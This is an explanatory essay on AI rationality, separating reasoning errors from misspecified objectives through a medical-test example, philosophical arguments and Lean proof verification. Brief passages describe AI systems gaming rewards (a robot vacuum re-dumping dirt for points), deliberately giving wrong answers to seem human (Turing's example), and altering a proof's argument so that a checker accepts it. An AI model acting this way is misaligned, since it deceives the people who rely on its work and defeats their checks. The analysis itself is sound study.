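# Can learned systems be irrational? Reasoning errors and misspecified objectives

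## What rationality, error and objective mean for a machine

Rationality means believing what one's evidence supports and choosing the actions that best serve one's objectives. Philosophers, economists and psychologists developed the idea to describe people. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) applied it to machines, and many of them say they aim to build a "rational agent", a program that acts as well as possible on what it has observed. It is less clear whether such a program can be irrational. Computers carry out arithmetic and logic almost without error, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that programs trained on data invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice. These programs also sometimes do things that none of their builders wanted.

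A learned system that seems irrational may be reasoning badly, or it may be reasoning well in pursuit of something other than what its designers intended. The two diagnoses are easy to confuse, partly because people use the word "rational" so loosely. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed the field and found no agreed definition: a rational decision might be the one closest to what a human would make, the one with the best outcome, or a good one reached quickly. MIT's *The philosophical puzzle of rational artificial intelligence* quotes a student on a university course about the problem, who wondered whether the irrational party was the humans, the machine learning systems, or mathematics and logic themselves. Much of the disagreement depends on definitions, so they come first.

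### Learned systems, training signals and policies

A conventional program follows rules that its programmers wrote. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting numbers to fit data or rewards. Today's general-purpose AI systems learn this way, by a method called deep learning. Data pass through layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between units are called weights. When the system makes a mistake in training, an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the error. An image system learns to recognise edges and faces as its weights change, without a programmer specifying what they look like.

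The training signal is the data, labels, grades or rewards that training adjusts the system to fit. A large AI model is usually trained on several of these. In pre-training, it processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Developers may then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further on a chosen dataset, such as a large collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, the signal is a reward, a number that is high for desirable outputs and low for undesirable ones. For some tasks the reward comes from people's stated preferences, and for mathematics or computer code it can come from checking whether the answer is right.

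Developers choose the training signal but not the rule that the trained weights compute, and that rule may be wrong for several reasons. The data may misrepresent the conditions in which people will use the system, the rewards may omit something the developers care about, or training may produce a bad rule even when the data and rewards are good.

A policy is the rule that specifies what a system does in each situation it may face. It can be a lookup table or the result of a long computation, and it can assign probabilities to actions instead of specifying a single one. In either case, the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour (Vanderbilt University lecture slides, 2019). *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), describes the same thing as a table with one row for every possible history of observations. An experimenter could in principle fill in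 the table by trying every history and recording the response, but even a chess player's table would need about 35<sup>100</sup> rows.

A system's policy, meaning what it does for each input, is different from the program that produces it. Russell and Norvig give the example of a calculator's square-root key. One calculator might look up the answer in a stored list and another might compute it by repeated approximation, but if both display the same digits for every input, they have the same policy. Bad reasoning happens in the program, and the policy may not reveal it.

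### Two kinds of rationality

Theoretical rationality is believing what one's evidence supports, by the standards of logic and probability. Practical rationality is choosing the actions that best serve one's objectives, given one's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* presents them as two systems of norms, one for belief and one for action, and allows for failure in both. Someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour, while judging that they should go back to work, may have no false beliefs but still fails to act on their own judgement.

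A reasoning error is a step from evidence to belief, or from belief and objective to action, that breaks a norm of good inference or choice. To apply this definition to a machine, we need to say what its beliefs are. Here, a "belief" is a claim or probability that the system's calculations rely on, and the term does not imply that the machine is conscious. A belief is easy to find in a program with a labelled variable for the chance of rain, but it can be very hard to find in a network with billions of weights, and some philosophers would question whether such a network has beliefs at all.

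### Consistency, correctness and success

People call a system irrational when it contradicts itself, when it is wrong, and when things turn out badly. These are separate complaints.

Consistency concerns how attitudes fit together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of a person who intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires sitting the entrance exam, and does not intend to sit it. An observer can see that these attitudes conflict without knowing the person's grades, finances or prospects, which makes consistency convenient to test for. It is also a weak requirement, because a believer in astrology meets it if all their beliefs agree with one another. Formal decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, mostly requires only consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account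 of rationality, which sets aside whether an agent's values are appropriate and its beliefs reasonable.

A belief is correct if it matches the world. Sound reasoning can still produce a false belief. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a well-known case in which Lois has no way of knowing that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she is not irrational if she eats it. A belief can also be correct without sound reasoning, as when someone makes a lucky guess.

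Success depends on how things turn out, so a rational action can still fail. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls from an airliner. Crossing was rational because it would nearly always have gone well and nothing he could perceive warned him of the danger. They add that a pedestrian with radar for detecting falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational.

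Rationality, in the sense used here, requires consistency and also requires beliefs to fit the evidence. It does not guarantee correctness or success. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that most philosophers who study belief count ignoring one's evidence as a failure of rationality, while a minority reserve the word "rational" for consistency alone. The majority view is also more useful for machines, because a diagnostic program that disregarded every scan it received could be perfectly consistent, and nobody would want to call its reasoning sound.

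### Objectives, intended and otherwise

Judging an agent's success also requires a standard. Russell and Norvig call this standard the performance measure and have an outside observer set it. They define an ideal rational agent as one that does whatever it can expect to score highest on that measure, given everything it has perceived and any knowledge its designers built in. A measure based on the agent's own opinion of its performance would be useless, because the agent could get a perfect score by deluding itself that it had done well.

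The definition does not require the measure to be a good one. A later edition of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it cleans up. A rational robot can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it again. The chapter warns that with a rational agent, "what you ask for is what you get", and recommends awarding points for a clean floor instead.

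The clean floor was the intended objective, meaning what the designers or users want the system to achieve. The points for dirt were a misspecified objective, meaning a reward, grade or instruction that fails to capture the intended one. The robot makes no reasoning error. It looks foolish only to someone who judges it by how clean the floor is. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, appear irrational for the same reason: people judge them by standards that differ from their training goals. That may be too generous as a general account, but it could be true in any particular case, and one has to rule it out before blaming the reasoning.

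### Two rules for a rational agent

Theoretical rationality has a precise form when beliefs come in degrees. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) includes a version that suits medical tests. Write D for "the patient has the disease" and + for "the test is positive". Then

P(D given +) = P(D) × P(+ given D) ÷ [P(D) × P(+ given D) + P(not D) × P(+ given not D)]

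P(D) is the prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. P(+ given D) is the test's sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive. P(+ given not D) is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of people who are sick and test positive, and the denominator is the share of all people who test positive.

Bayes' rule is easier to see in odds. The odds of disease after a positive test equal the odds before it multiplied by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. A test that is ten times as likely to come up positive in the sick as in the healthy therefore multiplies the odds by ten, whatever they were, so the final odds still depend on the starting odds.

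For practical rationality the usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has a value of 5 and leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their order and the chance of rain are unchanged, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so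 the walker should leave it. An objective can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still lead to the wrong choice, because the sizes of the numbers matter too.

Expected utility theory has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, and describes challenges from infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Calculating expected utility also takes computation, and on some views a system with limited computation does best by accepting occasional errors. None of these difficulties arises in a case with two acts and a few small, definite numbers.

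### A worked case: whether to treat

Suppose 1% of the people who come to a clinic have a disease. A test catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 9% of the healthy. Treating a sick person does 4 units of good, treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm, and leaving anyone untreated counts as 0. A patient has just tested positive, no further test is available, and a machine must decide whether to treat.

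The figures for the disease and the test come from *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011), a psychologist's account of how doctors misread test results. Gigerenzer recommends counting people. Of every 1,000 who come in, 10 are sick, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 people with positive results are sick, or about 9.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer: 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0891) ≈ 0.092.

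Next comes the choice. If p is the chance of disease, treating has an expected utility of 4p − (1 − p), and not treating has an expected utility of 0. Treatment becomes worthwhile where the two are equal. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer use calculations of this kind to work out when a doctor should treat, test further or do neither. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula for a case with no further test, where B is the benefit to the sick and H the harm to the healthy:

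treatment threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

With B = 4 and H = 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The patient's chance of disease is 9.2%, well below the threshold, so the right choice is not to treat. Treating has an expected utility of about −0.54. Over the 98 positive results, the clinic would gain 36 units from treating the 9 sick people and lose 89 from treating the healthy ones.

### Three systems that treat anyway

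Imagine three learned systems, any of which the clinic might have bought, and all of which recommend treatment after a positive test.

The prevalence-blind system has the right figures but leaves the 1% prevalence out of its calculation. It treats the test's 90% sensitivity as the chance that this patient is sick. Its objective is the intended one, and treatment would be right if the chance of disease really were 90%, so the fault is a reasoning error. This error, known as the base-rate fallacy, is common in humans. When Gigerenzer put the question to 160 gynaecologists, 60% answered that the chance of cancer was between 80% and 90%.

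The underpriced system correctly computes a 9.2% chance of disease. But its designers set the training penalty for treating a healthy person at 0.05, when the true harm is 1, perhaps because they counted the price of the pills and forgot the side effects. With B = 4 and H = 0.05, the treatment threshold falls to 1 ÷ 81, or about 1.2%, far below 9.2%. This system has a misspecified objective. Its reward ranks the outcomes correctly, with curing the sick at the top and treating the healthy at the bottom, but the penalty for treating the healthy is too small. A developer who watched only the reward would see nothing wrong, since treating all 98 positives gains about 32 units on the training scale, while the patients lose 53 on the true one.

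The transplanted system was trained in a hospital where 30% of patients had the disease, then moved to the clinic, where 1% do. It has no information about the difference, so it still uses a prevalence of 30% and calculates the probability of disease as 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.063), or 81%. The arithmetic is correct, but the system has a false belief because its data were accurate only for the hospital. Russell and Norvig give a similar example of a clock that travels with its owner from California to Australia and still shows Californian time. They decline to call the clock irrational, because it cannot perceive that it has moved.

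| System | Chance of disease it computes | Its threshold for treating | Expected utility of treating, by its own figures | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound system | 9.2% | 20% | −0.54 | None |
| Prevalence-blind | 90% | 20% | +3.5 | Reasoning error |
| Underpriced | 9.2% | 1.2% | +0.32 | Misspecified objective |
| Transplanted | 81% | 20% | +3.05 | False belief from bad data |

Only the prevalence-blind system is inconsistent, because its 90% figure conflicts with its other figures. All three systems would also leave a patient with a negative result untreated, so they follow the same policy in a clinic where the test result is the only input. Telling them apart would require varying the prevalence or the rewards and seeing which change alters each system's choice.

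### Why the diagnosis matters

The clinic has good reason to want that test, because each fault needs a different repair and the wrong repair can make things worse.

The prevalence-blind system needs better inference, which people, at least, can be taught. After a single session on counting patients instead of working with percentages, 87% of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists could do the calculation. Changing only how the numbers are presented also helps. In Hoffrage and Gigerenzer's *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, physicians got 10% of cases right when they saw probabilities and 46% when they saw counts. Gigerenzer remarks that the format makes no difference to a computer program. That is true of a program that applies Bayes' rule from a written formula, but it may not be true of one that learned from examples.

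New prevalence data would not help this system, because it already has the correct figure and does not use it. Raising the penalty for treating healthy people would stop the unwanted treatments only once the penalty exceeded 36 units, when its correct value is 1. The treatment threshold would then rise above 90%, and the system would treat nobody at any hospital, including patients who test positive at the 30% hospital, most of whom are sick and need treatment.

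Changing the penalty from 0.05 to 1 would fix the system in which it was set too low. More training in probability, a larger network or more patient records would not help, because the system's estimate is already right. Better estimates would only make it more reliable at finding everyone above a threshold that is far too low.

The transplanted system needs only the correct local prevalence. Its test multiplies the odds of disease by ten, so treating a patient who tests positive is right wherever prevalence is above roughly 2.4%. The system made good decisions at its old hospital, and retraining it to be warier of treatment in general would make those decisions worse.

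This last diagnosis holds only while the system has no evidence that it has moved. If follow-up reports begin to show that only about 9 in every 100 of its positive patients are sick, rather than the 81 it estimated, the system should revise its estimate. If the estimate stays at 81% after thousands of such reports, the system is ignoring its evidence, and its innocent false belief has become a reasoning error. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a similar failure in the female sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow and goes inside to check the burrow. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do so dozens of times without changing the plan. In the same chapter, a rational agent looks before it crosses a road, because looking takes little effort and the risk is large. By that standard,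 a system that could have asked the clinic for its prevalence, but treated patients without asking, was at fault from the first patient.

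## The view that a machine built on logic cannot be irrational

The prevalence-blind system at the clinic runs on an ordinary computer, which copies, compares and multiplies numbers without a slip. Some people infer that such a machine cannot be irrational at all. It may receive bad data or bad instructions, but it processes them logically, and logic is the standard by which we call other things irrational. Set out step by step, the argument is:

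1. Every step that a computer takes follows a fixed rule.
2. The rules are those of logic and arithmetic. Such rules preserve truth, which means that they never lead from true statements to a false one.
3. So whatever a computer concludes follows from what it started with.
4. So a false conclusion must come from a false starting point, and the reasoning in between is as rational as logic itself.

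The argument seems to apply to learned systems too. Once training has set the weights, a network computes its output through multiplications, additions and simple comparisons that a patient person could do on paper.

### Lucas and the machine as a formal system

The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave an unusually explicit version of the first three steps. A formal system consists of starting formulas, called axioms, and rules for deriving others from them. A proof is a list in which every formula is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) held that any machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system", because it has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, the record of what the machine does becomes a formal proof. Lucas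 allowed for machines with a random element, as long as it selects only among permitted steps. Such a machine may add a random number to both sides of an equation, but the number must be the same on each side.

Lucas also thought that an inconsistent machine would be easy to recognise, because it would affirm anything. This follows from a standard logical argument. Suppose a system has proved both "the patient is sick" and "the patient is not sick". From the first it can derive "the patient is sick or the Moon is made of cheese", since an "or" statement is true if either half is. From that and the second, it can derive "the Moon is made of cheese". It could derive any other sentence the same way. People contradict themselves without asserting everything, and Lucas explained this by treating human contradictions as mistakes, comparable to a machine's occasional malfunctions rather than its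 normal operation. On this account, a working computer that gives mostly sensible answers must be consistent.

Lucas wanted to show that human minds are not machines. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable. Lucas argued that a person can see that this sentence is true, while the corresponding machine cannot prove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes his later description of the argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof", to be applied to any machine someone proposes.

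Lucas thought a machine could follow rules and still be irrational. He imagined an inconsistent machine with an extra rule that whenever it proves both a statement and its negation, it throws out the one with the longer proof. The machine would never display a contradiction, but Lucas called it "arbitrary and irrational" because it would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject the same form on another just to avoid contradicting itself. This machine follows a definite rule at every step, so his example counts against step 4.

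### Newell and the principle of rationality

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, also built rationality into the description of a machine, but he began with the way people talk about whole agents, whereas Lucas began with a machine's smallest operations. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as its circuits and its program. In 1982 Newell proposed another level on top, the knowledge level, where a system has only goals, knowledge and actions that it can take. The single law of behaviour at this level is the "principle of rationality", under which an agent that knows an action will lead to one of its goals selects that action. Newell then defined an agent's knowledge as whatever an observer has to attribute to it for the principle to predict what it does.

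These definitions leave no room for an irrational agent. An observer who sees an agent pass over a useful action must conclude that it did not know about the action or did not have the goal. When programmers say that a program cannot do something because it lacks some piece of knowledge, Newell took them to mean that no amount of processing by its existing processes on its existing data would produce the action. If nothing in the clinic's prevalence-blind program ever reads the stored prevalence, then the program does not know the prevalence in this sense, and at the knowledge level it looks ignorant. But a programmer who opens the code will find the correct figure in memory and a procedure that doesn't use it, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by irrational.

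Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete and did not claim that its description of an agent always fits. By his definition, an agent that knows some axioms also knows everything that follows from them, which is untrue of a student who has just learned the axioms. One of his examples is a complaint to someone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but has written 5. To explain such an error, an observer has to look at the processing one level down. The principle of rationality can therefore be used to predict agents that reason well enough for the task, such as someone finding the way to their own bedroom. It fails where reasoning errors occur, so it cannot show that machines never make them.

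### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought that the already old claim that machines cannot make mistakes rested on a confusion between "errors of functioning" and "errors of conclusion". An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical objects with no parts that could break. These cannot make errors of functioning by definition, so Turing accepted that in this sense machines never make mistakes.

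An error of conclusion is a false statement in a machine's output. It can arise only when the output has a meaning, as when the machine types equations or English sentences. Turing saw no reason why a machine could not make such errors. It might type "0 = 1" over and over. It might also draw conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from observed cases to unobserved ones, and such a method must be expected to go wrong sometimes. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French, because they have seen too little of the world. Learned systems also generalise from limited samples, so they can make errors of conclusion even when every component works.

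Turing's category of errors of conclusion is broader than irrationality. The transplanted system's estimate of 81%, for example, was an error of conclusion but not a reasoning error. Some wrong answers are not even mistakes by the machine's own standard. Turing proposes a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, and he points out that its program would introduce deliberate arithmetic mistakes because perfect accuracy would give it away. In one of his sample exchanges, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621 instead of 105721. A machine that gave this answer to seem human would be reasoning well towards a goal other than correct addition.

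### Hofstadter's levels

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a fuller account of how faultless machinery can produce false or foolish output. He argued that a system that handles symbols can have meaning on more than one level, and that each level has its own standard of correctness. His main example is the brain. A neuron in effect adds up its incoming signals and fires if the total passes a threshold, and it doesn't make careless mistakes in the sum. Yet people still believe false things and argue badly, even though their thinking depends on these neurons. A diner may be unable to choose between two dishes while each of their neurons works normally. Hofstadter saw no reason why a computer's hardware could not likewise work perfectly while the program running on it was confused or showed bad judgement.

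The same argument appears in current debates about AI. *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, answers no, because thinking that runs on a computer need not have the qualities we associate with computers, just as human thinking need not have the qualities of neurotransmitters.

Real neurons are noisy, and many small malfunctions may explain some lapses in human reasoning. But they do not explain why most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists made the same mistake in the same direction, because random misfiring would have scattered their answers.

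Hofstadter used the distinction between levels to argue against Lucas. He agreed that a computer running an AI program is a concrete instance of a formal system. But that system describes the bottom level, where the hardware changes one pattern of symbols into another, while the program's claims about the world belong to a higher level. Lucas had assumed that anything that reasons must have the rules of textbook logic built in, including those that allow any conclusion to follow from a contradiction. Hofstadter thought it more plausible that an AI program's logical ability would emerge from its general intelligence, as it does in people. The program would then not have to include those rules, and it could contradict itself without having to conclude, for example, that the Moon is made of cheese.

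This also undermines Lucas's comparison between contradictions and malfunctions. A two-line program can print "0 = 1", then print "0 ≠ 1", and stop. Its output is contradictory, but nothing has malfunctioned, and the program has not printed every possible statement.

### Where the argument goes wrong

Let M be a program, i an input and S a sentence such as "this patient is sick". If we follow Lucas and write out M's operations as a proof, we get a proof of the following:

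*M outputs "S" on input i.*

The argument at the start of this section treats that as a proof of something else:

*S.*

The first is a claim about which symbols appear on a screen, and it can be provably true while S is false. To infer S from it, we need the extra premise that M outputs S on such inputs only when S is true. If the question is whether M is rational rather than whether it is right, the weaker premise that M outputs S only when its evidence supports S is enough. Both premises concern the relation between the program and its subject matter, so checking that the computer has executed each instruction correctly will not establish either of them.

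In Turing's example, a program has one instruction, which is to print the characters "0 = 1". The rule for that instruction is that the characters between the quotation marks appear on the screen. From the rule and the program, anyone can prove that "0 = 1" will appear. The proof is correct and the computer executes the program correctly, but the equation it prints is false.

A small network can go wrong in the same way while doing some real calculation. Suppose that two drugs treat the same condition, that a patient should take exactly one of them, and that taking both is dangerous. The network has to answer "yes" when a patient is on exactly one drug. Its input a is 1 if the patient takes the first drug and 0 otherwise, and its input b does the same for the second. It computes two intermediate values and a score:

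h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

score = h₁ − h₂

It answers "yes" if the score is above 0.5.

| Patient takes | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| One drug | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Both drugs | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |

All the arithmetic in the table is right, but the network still approves the dangerous combination because one weight is wrong. If the score were h₁ − 2h₂, a patient on both drugs would correctly score 0. Arithmetic determines that 2 − 1 = 1, but not whether the network should subtract h₂ once or twice. Training might never correct the weight if nobody in the data took both drugs, because h₂ is 0 for everyone else.

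So far these examples show only that the outputs can be false, and a false output may come from good reasoning. The prevalence-blind system shows that outputs can also be irrational. It copies the test's sensitivity, 0.90, into the place in memory that holds the patient's chance of disease. The copying is perfect as a memory operation, but the same physical event is also an inference from the clinic's figures. It breaks a norm of good inference only under that second description, because the inference commits the base-rate fallacy.

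A defender of the view could reply that the computer only moves symbols around and people interpret them as claims about disease, so any error belongs to the people. This reply has some force, since Turing said that errors of conclusion require someone to attach a meaning to the output. But if the symbols have no meaning for the machine, then its correct answers are not good reasoning about disease either, and the defender must also give up the claim that the machine is as rational as logic.

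### Validity and soundness

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "Everyone who tests positive is sick; this patient tested positive; therefore this patient is sick" is valid, but it is not sound at the clinic, where about 89 of every 98 positive results belong to healthy people. Valid reasoning from false premises can reach a true or a false conclusion, and nothing in the derivation shows which.

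The word "sound" also applies to whole formal systems, and Lucas gives a good example of consistency without truth. Gödel's unprovable sentence is true, so its negation is false. If the original axioms of arithmetic are consistent, adding that negation to them produces no contradiction, but the enlarged system then has a false theorem about numbers. Lucas called this system unsound and thought it too wrong to consider seriously.

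The defender can accept all of this and still appeal to step 4, which allows for false starting points. Perhaps a network's weights are best understood as premises. Then the drug network reasons validly from a false premise about how to combine h₁ and h₂. The same defense applies to the prevalence-blind system. If one of its premises is "if a test catches 90% of the sick, then anyone who tests positive has a 90% chance of being sick", its conclusion follows validly from its figures.

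This defence works for every bad inference. A gambler who expects tails after five heads reasons validly if we supply the premise that a run of heads makes tails more likely. By this standard, the gynaecologists also reasoned flawlessly, and nobody ever makes a reasoning error. Even if we accept the standard, the fault remains, because theoretical rationality requires beliefs to fit the evidence, and the clinic's own figures contradict the supplied premise.

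Validity is the wrong standard for most of what learned systems do. A prediction about the next patient based on 10,000 earlier ones is not valid, however good it is, because the next patient may be an exception. By this standard, careful induction fails just as wild guessing does. Rules of valid inference also don't determine what a system should do. A program that spent all night deriving 1 = 1, 2 = 2 and 3 = 3 while a patient waited for a diagnosis would make no invalid inferences.

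### What a proof checker guarantees

The view is partly right, because for some programs people can establish the missing premise that links the output to the truth of what it asserts. The clearest case is a proof checker. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave the checking to software. Mathematicians' most popular choice is Lean, which is both a language for writing proofs and a program for checking them. Lean relies on a small trusted component, the kernel, which has to check every proof before anyone treats it as correct (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). If the kernel works as it should and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who or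 what wrote the proof, or how.

A proof released in November 2026 shows how much this can achieve. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof consists of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

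Claude is a learned system, and learned systems make mistakes in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

Confidence in the Riemann proof does not depend on Claude's reliability. The day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds: the Lean statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and several separate checkers accept the proof. These grounds would be just as strong if Claude had generated the 17 million lines at random.

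Any guarantee from valid rules depends on the axioms it starts from. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these are that statements which imply each other are equal, that one can pick an element from any nonempty collection, and that one can treat equivalent objects as identical. Almost all mathematicians accept them. Someone who rejected the second, a form of the axiom of choice, would have no reason on this evidence to accept the theorem.

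The first of the four grounds differs from the others because no checker can tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena gives an example of a short Lean statement that appears to express Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean would reject any attempted proof of it, but would accept a valid proof of a statement that was true but mistakenly weaker than intended.

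A person has to read about twenty lines, not 17 million, to know what the theorems assert about the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the clauses one at a time to see what each does. Without the clause that excludes negative even numbers, the statement is false, because the zeta function is zero at −2. Another clause excludes the number 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and its mathematical library happens to assign about −0.977 there. If the library had assigned 0 instead, the formal statement would be trivially false without that clause.

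The kernel is also a program, so someone has to show that it accepts only valid proofs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had produced it with AI assistance. The kernel was failing to check one part of certain definitions, and the proof had an ill-formed expression in that part. The kernel's purpose is to avoid errors of conclusion, but it made one here. The computer executed the kernel's code correctly and no component failed, so this was not quite what Turing meant by an error of functioning. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

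An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the false proof. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the proof got past both programs only because of two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developer had already fixed the one in nanoda, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

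The more ambitious remedy was to verify the checker itself. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a new kernel, con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The proof also does not rule out faults in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate the kernel into another programming language, then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof would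 now have to get past both of them, the official kernel, and the other checkers, which is a much smaller worry than a language model making a mistake somewhere in 17 million lines.

A checked proof guarantees nothing outside the formal text. Mathematicians often ask an AI system to translate an English proof into Lean, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a successful translation does not show that the English proof was correct. The AI may have changed the argument to get it accepted, in which case the Lean version proves its theorem but the English version may still have a gap. For the Riemann hypothesis, the readable account is far less complete than the checked one. Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long but leaves thirteen numbered hypotheses without complete proofs.

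The clinic could borrow some of this by requiring each of its systems to submit its calculation, and the figures it used, to a checker. The checker would reject the prevalence-blind system's 90% but pass the other two systems, because their conclusions follow from the figures they submit. Logic cannot settle whether those figures are right. Someone would have to compare the transplanted system's prevalence with the prevalence among the clinic's patients, and the underpriced system's penalty with the harm that unnecessary treatment does.

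## The view that training can produce bad reasoning

A proof checker accepts only valid steps because its programmers wrote the rules of inference into it. Nobody writes such rules into a language model, so if it reasons well, that is because good reasoning reduced its training loss. People who think training can produce bad reasoning point out that bad reasoning sometimes reduces the loss almost as much.

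The loss measures how badly a system's outputs fit the training examples. For systems that output probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log P for each example, where P is the probability the system gave to the actual outcome. A confident mistake therefore adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one. Training estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this many times. This procedure compares outputs with examples and does not check the steps in between. Two rules that give the same probabilities on every training example have the same loss, even if one is Bayes' rule and the other is a fallacy.

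### How a fallacy can survive training

The clinic's prevalence-blind system could have been trained on a research sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, chosen to include plenty of cases of a rare disease. At a prevalence of 50%, the chance of disease after a positive test is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.045), or 90.9%. A system that ignores the prevalence and repeats the test's sensitivity answers 90%. Its average loss on positive results, using natural logarithms, is 0.3051, almost the same as the 0.3046 for Bayes' rule. Because the prevalence is the same for everyone in the sample, the system can't learn from it how prevalence should change the answer. The difference in loss becomes large only after training, at the clinic, where the prevalence is 1% and the system's loss is 2.10, compared with 0.31 for Bayes' rule.

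More varied data would help, but a rare failure can have little effect on the average loss. If one positive result in every thousand came from a clinic like this one, the fallacy would add only about 0.002 to that average. Training might eventually remove the fallacy, but it can usually reduce the loss more by correcting other errors first.

Rewarding correct answers does not guarantee good reasoning either, if the grader looks only at the answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. The trick also works on 19/95 and 26/65, but it fails on 13/39, where it gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. A broad enough set of problems would eliminate the trick, but only because the pupil would start to lose marks for using it, so a bad step that hardly ever loses marks can remain.

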